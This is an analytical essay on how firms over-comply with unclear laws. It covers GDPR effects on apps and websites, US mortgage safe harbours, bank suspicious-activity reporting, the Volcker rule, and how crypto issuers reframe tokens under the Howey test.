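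Some of these apps probably broke the new rules, and the law was meant to stop them. Over-compliance would consist of lawful apps that developers withdrew or never launched. The study doesn't count those directly, but it does compare apps by the permissions they requested. Of the apps that requested at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of apps that requested none. The normal rate for all apps was roughly 4%, so even apps that requested no such permissions left unusually fast. That looks like over-compliance, although these apps can still record an online identifier and so handle personal data.

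Google may have removed many of these apps itself. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google announced minimum technical requirements for all apps in December 2017, then carried out the first large-scale removal of outdated apps in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's earlier action against intrusive apps and concluded that its timing did not fit, but they did not account for this later removal.

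Janßen and colleagues also could not find a comparison group unaffected by the GDPR. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left Google Play, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps from developers in six other countries, including Japan and India. The researchers take this as a sign that the GDPR affected the whole world, but a worldwide purge of apps by Google would produce the same pattern.

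The fall in launches is harder to attribute to Google, because Apple's store also fell from about 200,000 launches a quarter to about 100,000. On both stores the decline began before the law took effect, as one would expect if developers were planning ahead.

Even if the GDPR caused that decline, developers may have been avoiding its costs rather than its vagueness. Janßen and colleagues surveyed about 650 German developers in October 2019 and found that 8.6% had shelved a finished app because of the GDPR and 6.5% had deleted at least one. Asked what made the law difficult, 86.0% of developers named paperwork, 47.5% named extra expense and 36.9% said they did not know the rules in enough detail. One developer had removed several small apps to reduce risk and "because of the uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". By this account, unclear law led to over-compliance, but the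 survey suggests that cost and paperwork troubled more developers. Those who lacked knowledge of the details may also include some who had not read a clear rule.

In the same survey, 62.4% of developers said they collected no personal data. Some of them were probably wrong, since online identifiers count as personal data. When a legal category is unclear, a firm can fail to comply without realizing it.

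### Websites and their technology vendors

Websites use outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors or host video. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly, so researchers can see which vendors a site uses. Johnson and colleagues scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR took effect and 12.4 a week later, a drop of 15%. The number of advertising vendors per site fell the most, by 24%.

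A site could lawfully have kept every vendor if its visitors had given valid consent, so some sites that dropped vendors gave up lawful activity. For sites without valid consent, dropping vendors was ordinary compliance, because the law requires firms to limit the personal data they process. Researchers cannot distinguish between these cases using the scans.

Sites mostly kept the biggest vendors. Vendor market concentration rose 17% in that first week, and Google and Facebook gained share. Johnson and colleagues suggest that businesses may prefer large vendors because large vendors seem more likely to comply, which limits the businesses' own legal risk. If so, some small vendors that obeyed the law lost business because their customers could not tell that they complied. Sites may also have dropped small vendors because their products were worse. Visitors' choices do not seem to explain the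 increase, since concentration rose whether or not sites asked for consent.

By the end of 2018, total vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, although sites still used 6% fewer advertising vendors. The text of the GDPR did not change in those months, so a constant compliance cost cannot explain the recovery. Sites may have noticed that nobody was being fined, or settled on a more relaxed reading of the law, as Raskolnikov expects when a regulator stays silent about a vague standard. The number of vendors per site had also been growing for years, which may account for some of the recovery. Some sites may have switched vendors off while they arranged consent tools, but adoption of such tools explains less than 2% of the rebound. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, so they trust the first week's figures most.

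### Blocked visitors and sites beyond the law's reach

When the GDPR took effect, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and many other US news sites blocked visitors from Europe. Showing news to Europeans was legal, and publishers could have shown their pages without tracking anyone. They could also argue that the law did not apply to them, because a foreign site does not target Europeans merely by being available to them. But the GDPR also covers foreign firms that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, which may include sites that track readers to sell advertising. Johnson and colleagues note that firms were confused about the meaning of "targeting" until the EU's board of data protection regulators clarified it in November 2018.

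Publishers that block European readers are clearly giving up lawful activity, but uncertainty may not be the reason. A local newspaper with few European readers loses almost nothing by turning them away, whereas lawyers and consent tools cost money even when the rules are clear. Uncertainty would better explain why some publishers lifted their blocks soon after the November 2018 guidance, and cost would better explain why others kept theirs for years.

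Johnson and colleagues found that sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share or none. They suspect this is because a GDPR fine depends on global revenue. However, a site with few European visitors also loses less advertising income by cutting vendors for them, so the finding doesn't settle whether fear of the fine was the cause.

Some sites changed even though the law did not bind them. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that sites for non-EU audiences also reduced their connections to vendors. Such over-compliance need not come from doubt about the law. Multinational companies often apply EU-level protections everywhere because running several systems is more complicated, according to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review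 of research on web tracking.

### Reporting breaches to be safe

Breach reports are a good candidate for over-compliance because reporting costs little and failing to report can lead to a large fine. If a report costs, say, €2,000 in staff time and failing to report a reportable breach would bring a €100,000 fine, reporting is cheaper whenever the firm sees more than a 2% chance that its regulator would consider the breach reportable. But if a report is likely to prompt an investigation of the firm's security, the firm has a reason not to report.

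Evidence of over-reporting has to come from regulators judging how many breach reports fell below the threshold. A rise in reports is not enough, since firms may be having more breaches or obeying a duty they used to ignore. Unnecessary reports also take up the time of authorities that have little to spare. In a 2020 survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they did not have enough staff, money or technical resources.

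The Commission's Digital Omnibus would require firms to tell the regulator only about breaches likely to cause a high risk. It would also create a single reporting point for data and cybersecurity incidents, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, though the Council prefers national ones. The higher threshold should reduce the number of reports, but firms would still have to judge what "high" means. Making reports easier to file would, by itself, encourage firms to report when in doubt.

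### Attempts to isolate clarity

None of these studies compares firms under clearer and vaguer versions of the same duty. The GDPR's arrival was closer to a test of heavier penalties. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of tracking in mobile apps, notes that the EU's previous data protection law was very similar, so the legal obligations of companies that track users did not change substantially. Regulators had rarely enforced the old law against technology companies. Websites had therefore operated under a vague definition of personal data for years, and they cut back on vendors within days of the larger fines taking effect. This supports the idea that an unclear rule matters more when the penalty is heavy. However, the GDPR also brought stricter standards and new record-keeping duties, which made complying more expensive at the same time.

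The November 2018 guidance on targeting changed how clear the rules were without changing the fines. Johnson and colleagues' last scan came only weeks later, when vendor use had already recovered, so their data provide little evidence of its effect. They also scored national regulators for strictness, using a 2008 survey of 4,835 organisations that handle personal data. Germany and Sweden came out strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece most lenient. But strictness is different from clarity, since a strict regulator may also publish detailed guidance, leaving its firms with a higher risk of fines but less doubt about the rules.

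*EDPS v SRB* gives researchers a better opportunity to study the effect of clearer rules, because it changed the law for recipients of coded data on a single day and left the size of the fines unchanged. They could compare how much coded data firms accepted before and after the September 2025 judgment, although any increase might reflect the more lenient rule as well as the clearer one.

### Firms that did too little

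While some sites were dropping vendors, many were also breaking the consent rules. The GDPR requires people to opt in, but Johnson and colleagues report that most sites seeking consent in 2018 asked visitors to click "OK" or search through "More Options" to refuse, and that sites loaded trackers before the visitor had answered. *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR* (2019) found that when visitors accepted the default, sites offering a choice generally stored more third-party cookies than sites offering no choice.

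Weak enforcement explains these banners better than unclear wording does. EU regulators had advised websites to get consent since 2012, and opting in is a fairly plain requirement. But regulators issued no fines for such practices until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. If the chance of paying the maximum fine of €20 million is one in 10,000, the expected cost is only €2,000. By comparison, Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that advertising prices fall by about half without cookie identifiers. Enforcement later increased, and Janßen and colleagues cite a count of 1,054 GDPR fines by April 2022, worth more than €1.6 billion in total.

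Users gained some privacy. The number of third-party cookies on British websites fell by 10% on average after the GDPR took effect, according to *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR*. The share of new apps that asked for a privacy-sensitive permission fell from about 50% to about 44%, though part of that decline had begun before then. But *Clash of the Trackers* (2019) cites a study of 1,200 popular European websites that found no significant difference overall.

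Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers lost about $29 per person a year from the missing apps and gained between $1.13 and $11.25 from less intrusive ones. To estimate the loss, they assume that the store will eventually lose almost half its apps because of the GDPR, and they put little weight on the dollar figure.

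## Over-compliance in lending, bank reporting and trading

Studies of the GDPR cannot cleanly separate the effects of unclear wording from those of compliance costs. US bank rules written after the 2007–2009 financial crisis allow closer comparisons, especially in mortgage lending.

### Mortgages just outside the safe harbour

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, requires mortgage lenders to check that borrowers can afford their loans. Under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that took effect in January 2014, a lender must make a "reasonable, good faith" judgment that the borrower can repay. It has to verify and consider eight factors, such as income, employment, other debts and credit history, but the rule does not say how much debt is too much. A borrower can sue over a breach within three years, or raise it at any time to resist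 foreclosure. The CFPB estimated that damages would average almost $30,000 when a borrower sues and over $50,000 when a borrower resists foreclosure, and the lender would also pay both sides' legal costs.

The CFPB also set precise criteria for "qualified mortgages", which count automatically as affordable. Among other conditions, the borrower's debt-to-income ratio (monthly payments on all debts divided by gross monthly income) could not exceed 43%. A lender that made such a loan at an ordinary interest rate had a safe harbour, meaning that a borrower's lawsuit would fail once the lender showed that the loan qualified. Lending to a household at 44% was still lawful, but the lender might have to defend its judgment of affordability in court.

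The CFPB temporarily exempted loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, were allowed to buy. The 43% limit therefore mattered mainly for "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for those companies to buy and made up about 5% of the market.

DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, used the exempt loans as a comparison group. Their data covered about 1.2 million fixed-rate loans for home purchases from 2010 to 2015. To estimate how many jumbo loans lenders would have made in 2014 without the rule, they took the 2013 pattern and adjusted it for changes in the exempt market. For each debt-to-income ratio d, the expected figure is

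expected(d) = jumbo₂₀₁₃(d) + [exempt₂₀₁₄(d) − exempt₂₀₁₃(d)]

Each term is the number of loans at ratio d divided by the number in the same market and year at ratios of 38% or less, which the rule was unlikely to affect. Multiplying the result by the number of jumbo loans at 38% or less in 2014 gives the expected number of loans at ratio d. The researchers then compared the shortfall above 43% with the surplus at or just below it. The surplus consists of loans that borrowers or lenders shrank to meet the limit, and the rest of the shortfall consists of loans that nobody made.

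About 35% of the expected jumbo loans with debt-to-income ratios above 43% were missing. About 20% were made below the limit instead, and 15% were not made at all. The loans not made were worth at least $600 million, or 2% of the jumbo market that year. When the method was tested on the years 2000 to 2013, before the rule existed, its median error was below 1%. Under other assumptions about how far below the limit borrowers might move, the share of loans not made ranged from 9% to 18%. It was 10% when adjustable-rate loans were included. Some borrowers seem to have switched to these because their lower initial rates reduce the ratio, although the payments can rise later.

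Borrowers who still got a loan above the limit paid 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more in interest, or about $1,700 to $2,600 over five years. The increase began at exactly 43% and was about the same at 44% as at 50%, so lenders were charging for the loan's legal status, not the borrower's extra debt.

Such a small price increase cannot explain the missing loans. The average jumbo borrower above the limit would have had to borrow about 4.4% less to get under it, but earlier research on mortgage demand suggests that an increase of this size reduces borrowing by at most 0.45%. DeFusco and colleagues conclude that lenders were turning borrowers away. Lenders that relied on brokers or other outside firms to collect borrowers' documents withdrew the most. Their share of jumbo lending above the limit fell by about 30 percentage points relative to their share below it. A lender that did not collect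 the documents itself has less reason to trust that they will hold up in court.

This is some of the best evidence that firms give up lawful activity near an unclear line. Qualified mortgages require broadly the same borrower checks as other mortgages, so paperwork explains little of the jump at 43%. The lost loans do not seem to have been especially risky either, since among jumbo loans made between 2005 and 2008, those above 43% defaulted about as often as those just below it. But a clearer standard would not have removed the whole difference, because a lender outside the safe harbour must pay lawyers even to defeat a weak claim. The estimate therefore measures what legal protection was worth to lenders, only part of which is due to vague wording.

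Banks' own accounts are consistent with these findings. RISMedia's *Mortgage Lending Constricted by Regulatory Burden* (2016) describes an American Bankers Association survey in which more than a quarter of banks said they made only qualified mortgages. About half made non-qualified mortgages only in targeted markets or with other restrictions.

### Lending while the limit was unknown

Before 2013, lenders did not know whether qualified mortgages would have a debt-to-income limit, or what it would be. In May 2011 the Federal Reserve, which was responsible for the rule before the CFPB, proposed standards for these mortgages without specifying a limit. Lenders guessed that it would fall between 36% and 43%. The CFPB announced the 43% limit in January 2013.

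Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2015), in *Lending on hold*, studied bank lending during those months. Drawing on more than 2,500 letters, they scored each bank's uncertainty by the share of uncertain and negative words in its public comments on the proposal. Among banks that had sent a letter, those one standard deviation more uncertain than average made 20% fewer loans at ratios of 37% to 43%, relative to loans below 21%. Across the market, the share of loans at 37% to 43% fell after the proposal and recovered once the CFPB announced the limit.

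This is close to a direct test of an unclear line, because the uncertainty ended on a known date. However, the more uncertain banks also cut lending to borrowers with debt-to-income ratios below 21%, which doubt about the limit does not explain, because those borrowers would have qualified under any limit that lenders expected. Doubt about the strength of the legal protection might explain it, since regulators were also deciding whether qualified mortgages would get a full safe harbour or only a presumption that borrowers could challenge. In the letters, uncertainty was linked even more closely with legal protection than with the debt-to-income limit.

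Banks that borrowers had sued more often before 2004 also cut lending more. But those banks may simply have feared lawsuits, however clear the rule was. In the journal version, Gissler and colleagues (2016) call the evidence "suggestive".

### Replacing the cut-off

The CFPB later reconsidered whether a debt-to-income ratio was a good measure of ability to repay, as Frame, Gerardi and colleagues describe in *Ability to repay a mortgage*. In December 2020 it replaced the 43% limit with a test based on the loan's price. The new test became mandatory in October 2022. A typical loan now qualifies if its annual rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark for low-risk borrowers, and it gets the full safe harbour if the gap is under 1.5 points. Lenders must still consider the borrower's debts, but no particular debt-to-income ratio disqualifies a loan.

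The new line is also sharp, but very few jumbo loans fall outside it. Of the more than 140,000 jumbo loans that DeFusco and colleagues studied, only 120 had interest rates high enough to weaken the safe harbour. Nearly all the others would now have full protection if they met the remaining conditions, whatever the borrower's debt-to-income ratio. If fear of liability kept lenders away, jumbo lending above 43% should have recovered after the change. But a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because mortgage rates rose steeply in 2022. Higher rates raise borrowers' debt-to-income ratios and discourage borrowing.

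### Suspicious-activity reports

A lender unsure about a loan can refuse to make it, but a bank unsure about a customer's payment can also report it and let the authorities decide. US banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more that they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" involve illegal funds or have no lawful purpose. They send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that makes them available to law enforcement.

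Banks must also report any cash transaction above $10,000, but criminals can avoid this precise rule by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains that the authorities left the term "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers could not learn what to avoid and banks would have to keep improving their methods. Authorities fine banks for failing to report payments that turn out to be laundering, but not for reporting innocent customers. Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was among the innocent customers banks reported.

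Takáts models a bank that can pay to monitor each payment and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering. If the signal is reassuring, the bank still reports the payment when

β × I × F > c

Here β is the chance that a payment with a reassuring signal is laundering, and I is the chance that the authorities uncover an unreported laundering payment. F is the fine and c is the cost of filing a report. A large enough fine makes it worthwhile for a bank to report every payment.

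Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 payments are laundering, a far higher share than in reality, and that monitoring judges 90% of payments correctly. The bank flags 180 payments, half of which are laundering, and misses 10 cases among the other 820. In Takáts's model, the authorities investigate harder where laundering is more likely. If their chance of uncovering the truth equals the share of laundering in each group, it is 50% for reported payments and about 1.2% for the rest, so they catch about 45 of the 100 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000 payments, the authorities learn nothing from its reports. Their chance is then 10% for every payment, and they catch only 10 launderers, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

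Suppose also that filing a report costs the bank $100 and monitoring a payment costs $20. Monitoring is then worthwhile for the bank only if the fine for each missed case is at least about $35,000. If the fine is above about $672,000, the bank reports every payment, because even a 1-in-6,724 chance of being fined has an expected cost of more than $100. Useful reporting therefore requires a fine between these two figures. Takáts also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities will investigate more and so be more likely to catch banks that miss a case.

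The uncertainty in this model is mostly about facts, since the bank does not know which payments are money laundering. A precise definition of "suspicious" would not remove that uncertainty. But vague wording can make the problem worse, because the bank must also guess how an official will later judge its decision not to report.

American data from the period fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that banks were learning to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". These trends are only weak evidence that heavier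 fines reduced prosecutions, since prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks. Filing has kept growing, and FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports from all types of institution in the 2023 fiscal year.

Evidence from Italy shows that more pressure on banks need not make their reports worse. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until the fine is high enough to make the bank report everything. Fines in Italy may not have reached that level. Inspectors can also examine how a bank monitors payments,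 whereas the fines in the model punish only missed cases.

Over-reporting is harder to recognise than a refusal to lend, which customers notice and researchers can measure by counting the missing loans. A bank that reports too much appears diligent, and each extra report may be defensible on its own. Over-reporting mainly harms investigators, who have to find the important reports among the rest, and innocent customers. Regulators who measure compliance by the number of reports could mistake over-reporting for success.

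### Changes to US reporting rules since 2025

In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published answers to common questions about suspicious-activity reports. The agencies told banks that a transaction near the $10,000 cash threshold does not by itself require a report, and that banks need not document a decision not to file one. The guidance addressed defensive reporting and record-keeping, but banks must still report when they have reason to suspect that a customer is splitting deposits to avoid the threshold.

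In April 2026 FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, and the Federal Reserve followed with a similar proposal in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), banks would put more resources into higher-risk customers, and supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. In Takáts's terms, the narrower focus lowers the expected fine for a single missed report, which should reduce the incentive to report everything. But "systemic" is unclear, and a cautious bank may keep filing because it does not know how many missed reports would count as a systemic failure.

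Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report so that they think harder before filing, and returning the money to the industry as a whole. Another suggestion is a safe harbour, a period without fines for banks that report well.

### The Volcker rule and bond dealing

Bond dealers, like mortgage lenders, can respond to an unclear rule by withdrawing a service. The Volcker rule, another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, bans banks from short-term trading on their own account but allows them to act as market-makers. A market-maker buys bonds from customers and holds them until it finds a buyer, earning the difference in price. A bank that buys $10 million of a falling bond may be serving a customer or betting on a recovery, and the purchase looks the same either way. Regulators tried to separate the two by limiting a trading desk's holdings to what it could reasonably expect customers to want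 in the near term. That demand is hardest to predict when most customers are selling.

Bao, O'Hara and Zhou (2018), in *The Volcker Rule and corporate bond market making in times of stress*, studied corporate bonds whose credit ratings had been cut, since a downgrade leads many holders to sell. They found that these bonds became harder to trade after the rule. Dealers subject to the rule did less market-making, and other dealers did not make up the difference. In an earlier version, they put more weight on other dealers providing some extra liquidity, but still concluded that stressed bonds became less liquid overall.

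Other banking rules were changing in those years, including the Basel III international capital standards and the Federal Reserve's reviews of large banks' capital. Bao and colleagues found that dealers covered by the Volcker rule changed their behaviour even when those other rules did not constrain them. This makes the Volcker rule a more likely cause, but it does not show how much of the change was over-compliance. Some of the dealing that disappeared may have been the speculation that Congress meant to stop, and researchers cannot tell a dealer's purpose from trading records.

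Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, rejected the study's broader implications. Its *AFR Response to Federal Reserve Discussion Paper* (2017) points out that the researchers examined 687 bonds over eleven years, whereas about 8,000 corporate bonds trade on a typical day. It also argues that stressed bonds are the most dangerous ones for banks to hold. The small sample is a good reason not to generalise to the whole market. It matters less for the narrower question of whether dealers withdraw when the line is hardest to judge, because that effect would be expected in downgraded bonds.

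Across the market, the effect on customers seems to have been small. Bessembinder, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) found that the average cost of trading corporate bonds had not risen notably by 2016, although bank-owned dealers were committing less of their own capital. This does not contradict Bao and colleagues, because an average can hide worse conditions for the few bonds under stress. Market-wide comparisons also have trouble separating the Volcker rule's effect from that of other regulation. *The effects of the Volcker rule on corporate bond trading*, a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, tries to isolate the rule's effect by using its exemption for underwriting (helping companies sell new bonds), which does not apply to other banking rules.

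In 2019 the regulators made it easier to check whether trading counts as market-making. They now presume that a trading desk meets the limit on its holdings if it sets suitable internal risk limits and stays within them. Comparing dealing before and after this change could help isolate the effect of unclear wording, but the pandemic disrupted bond markets only weeks after the change took effect in January 2020.

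## Reframing financial products

Mortgage lenders and bond dealers gave up business near an unclear legal boundary, but companies that issue digital tokens more often kept selling and changed how they described or designed the product. US law requires anyone who sells a security to register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information for investors, unless an exemption applies. An issuer avoids these requirements if its token is not a security.

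### The Howey test

The legal definition of "security" includes items such as stocks and bonds, but also the "investment contract", which Congress left undefined. The Supreme Court defined the term in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). A Florida company had sold plots of citrus grove to people who gave it control of the land in return for a share of the profits. The Court ruled that these buyers had made an investment rather than simply bought land. Under the resulting Howey test, a sale is an investment contract if someone invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits from the efforts of others.

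A sale must have all of these elements to be an investment contract. The SEC's (2026) release on crypto assets describes how courts interpret most of them.

- The "money" can be anything of value, including goods or services, but the buyer must give it up in exchange for the asset.
- A common enterprise usually means that buyers' money goes into one pool, or that their fortunes rise and fall together. The SEC had at times suggested that the test did not require one, but now accepts that it does.
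- The buyer must reasonably expect a profit. Someone who buys a thing to use it is a customer, so the Supreme Court held in 1975 that shares in a housing cooperative were not securities.
- The "efforts of others" must be managerial work that decides whether the venture succeeds. Clerical tasks do not count.

The Court kept the test flexible so that sellers could not escape the law by inventing new instruments. Lower courts have since found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and whisky. Like "suspicious" in bank reporting, "investment contract" is a vague term meant to stop people from avoiding the rules by relabeling what they do.

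Tokens are hard to classify because one token can be both a product and an investment. Suppose a start-up sells 10 million tokens at $1 each to build a file-storage network, and promises that people can later pay for storage with them. A buyer with files to store looks like a customer and one who plans to resell looks like an investor, though their tokens are identical. The classification can also change over time, because once the network runs without the start-up, buyers may no longer depend on the efforts of others.

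### Changing the words and the design

Issuers usually dispute one element of the Howey test. Those who call their product a "utility token" dispute the expectation of profit. In 2017 Munchee, a California company with a restaurant-review app, told buyers that it had analysed its "utility" tokens under Howey and saw little legal risk. But nobody could yet spend the tokens, and Munchee had promoted them as likely to rise in value. The SEC intervened, and the company stopped the sale and refunded buyers. This was a failed attempt at reframing, because the label did not reduce buyers' risk. If Munchee had built a working product before selling the tokens, buyers would not have borne the risk that it would never exist.

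Issuers can use governance rights to argue that token holders do not rely on the "efforts of others", since holders vote on matters such as software upgrades and spending. The SEC rejected a version of this argument in its 2017 report on The DAO, an investment fund whose token holders voted on projects. Holders could vote only on proposals approved by curators, whom the organisers had chosen. Voting rights reduce a buyer's dependence on managers if holders can overrule them, but a small holder's vote may have very little influence.

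Founders who call their network decentralised extend the same argument by claiming that nobody is in charge. The SEC now calls a network decentralised if no person or group has operational, economic or voting control of it. Giving up control protects buyers from managers who might cheat them or walk away, but not from a fall in price. If the founders still control the code or most of the votes, calling the network decentralised does not give buyers that protection.

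Airdrops, which distribute tokens for free, remove the investment of money. Recipients pay nothing, but people who later buy the tokens from them can lose money, and an issuer that kept a large share may profit from those purchases. Under the SEC's 2026 interpretation, an issuer can reward people for past use of its network without creating an investment contract. The interpretation does not cover an issuer that announces the reward first, so that people use the network to earn it. Two issuers could therefore give the same tokens to the same users and be treated differently because of when they announced the reward.

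Some token issuers defended themselves on geographic grounds. In June 2023 the SEC sued the crypto exchanges Binance and Coinbase and named a number of tokens as securities. According to CoinDesk (2023), Polygon Labs replied that it had never targeted the US, and the foundation behind the NEAR token pointed to the token's status as a "payment token" under Swiss law. An issuer that excludes American buyers, like the US newspapers that blocked European readers, gives up customers instead of changing its product. The law firm Dechert argues that the legal uncertainty pushed some issuers offshore and left US investors with fewer options and protections.

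### SEC v. Ripple

In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple Labs, a technology company, for selling its token XRP without registration. Judge Analisa Torres decided the main question in July 2023 and treated Ripple's sales differently depending on who had bought the tokens.

Ripple had raised $728 million by selling XRP to institutional investors, according to Wolters Kluwer (2023). The judge ruled that these sales were investment contracts, because the buyers paid Ripple and it used the money to develop uses for XRP and increase its value. She ruled that sales through exchanges were not, because those buyers did not know whether their money was going to Ripple and, according to Patterson Belknap's *SEC v. Ripple Labs*, many may never have heard of the company. She reached the same conclusion about XRP that Ripple had distributed for $609 million in "consideration other than cash". The law firm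 Greenberg Traurig calls the rulings on exchange sales and other distributions a departure from the SEC's earlier victories over the token issuers LBRY, Kik and Telegram.

XRP carried the same risk of losing value however it was sold. Under the ruling, securities law protected institutions but not exchange customers, who probably knew less. An issuer could therefore avoid the securities category by selling through an exchange instead of by contract. That would be reframing as defined here, since the buyer's risk would be no lower.

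In August 2024 the court ordered Ripple to pay $125 million, about 17% of what it had raised from institutions, and barred it from future violations. The SEC had wanted $2 billion, according to *Ripple's Garlinghouse Says SEC Dropped Landmark Crypto Case* (Kharif and Basak, 2025). The law firm Fenwick explains that the judge refused to make Ripple hand over its profits because the SEC had not proved that investors were harmed.

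Ripple and the SEC both appealed, then agreed to settle if the judge would cut the penalty to $50 million and lift the injunction. PYMNTS's *Ripple and SEC End Legal Battle by Dropping Appeals* reports that she refused. They dropped their appeals on 7 August 2025, so the penalty stood and no higher court ruled on the difference between institutional and exchange sales.

### What happened to tokens the SEC named

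Market prices give some idea of how much the category matters. Saggu, Ante and Kopiec (2025), in *Uncertain Regulations, Definite Impacts*, studied 48 occasions between 2019 and 2023 when the SEC publicly classified a traded token as a security. For each token they estimated its usual relationship with Bitcoin from roughly 140 earlier days:

expected return = α + β × Bitcoin's return

α is the token's own average drift, and β is how strongly it moves with Bitcoin. The researchers subtracted the expected return from the actual return each day and added up the differences, counting the announcement as day 0.

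| Tokens the SEC named | Number | Days 0–2 | Days 0–6 | Days 0–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | −5.2% | −12.2% | −17.2% |
| Binance and Coinbase lawsuits, June 2023 | 16 | −6.5% | −22.7% | −18.0% |
| Lawsuit against the exchange Bittrex, April 2023 | 6 | −4.4% | −9.3% | −25.2% |
| Coinbase insider-trading case, July 2022 | 9 | −5.2% | −2.5% | +0.8% |

None of the changes in the July 2022 group was statistically significant, so an SEC classification did not always depress prices. The average may also exaggerate the effect, because a third of the sample comes from two consecutive days in June 2023, when the SEC was also threatening the exchanges where these tokens traded. The sample also includes tokens from FTX and Terra, crypto businesses that had collapsed before the SEC named them.

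Part of the damage probably came through intermediaries. Schwartz (2023) reported that brokers become reluctant to offer a token once the SEC has named it. In the June 2023 group, the largest daily falls were 7.1% and 5.9%, on days five and six, just after the trading app Robinhood announced it would drop three of the tokens.

*The Unintended Consequences of SEC Crypto Enforcement Actions* (2025) attributes the falls in token prices to the lack of clear rules. But a clear rule that put these tokens in the more heavily regulated category would probably have lowered their prices too. The falls are better evidence of how costly that category is, and so of why issuers work to avoid it.

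### The law in late 2026

The SEC's release of March 2026 replaced its staff's 2019 guidance and sorted crypto assets into five types. Digital commodities, collectibles and tools are not securities, although someone can still sell them through an investment contract. Stablecoins, which aim to hold a steady value, may or may not be securities. Shares and other securities recorded on a blockchain remain securities. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Crypto Assets Superseding 2019 Staff Framework* points out that the release does not bind courts or create a safe harbour.

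The five types make many cases easier to classify, but issuers still have to judge when a token becomes part of an investment contract and how long it remains part of one. The law firm Davis Polk calls this the most prominent remaining uncertainty. The SEC's answer depends heavily on what the issuer promises. A business plan with milestones, a timeline, named staff and sources of funding is likely to create an expectation of profit, while a vague promise with no workable plan probably does not. An issuer can therefore improve its chance of avoiding investment contract status by telling buyers less, even though those buyers may face more risk.

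Issuers also have some control over when a token leaves the category. An investment contract ends once the issuer has done what it promised, and if it promised "decentralisation", its own description of the word determines whether it has done so. The contract can also end if the issuer publicly abandons the project. Investors in the original sale keep their legal claims, but later trading in the token may fall outside securities law just when the token's prospects have worsened.

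In August 2026 the SEC proposed rules called Regulation Crypto Assets. They would exempt offerings of up to $5 million over four years and others of up to $75 million, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) explains that they would also create a safe harbour for issuers that certify they have completed or permanently stopped their promised work. The Howey test would still determine what counts as an "investment contract", Sullivan & Cromwell notes. The rules were not in force in November, when Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures that they said could create loopholes, as Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*.

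Congress has settled the question only for some stablecoins. Under the GENIUS Act of July 2025, stablecoins from approved issuers are not securities. The act takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. A broader bill, the Clarity Act, would divide oversight of tokens between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. The Senate failed to advance it on 15 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026).

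### Did issuers have fair notice?

Issuers reply that they were trying in good faith to obey a law that nobody would explain. They have a reasonable case. Some SEC commissioners criticised the agency's habit of suing issuers before writing rules for them, and Coinbase formally asked for rules in July 2022. Federal judges disagreed about similar sales. The SEC's 2026 list of digital commodities includes XRP, Cardano and Solana, and a footnote adds Algorand and LBRY Credits. The SEC had named all five in earlier enforcement actions over unregistered securities. The change followed a new administration, and even a careful issuer could not have predicted it.

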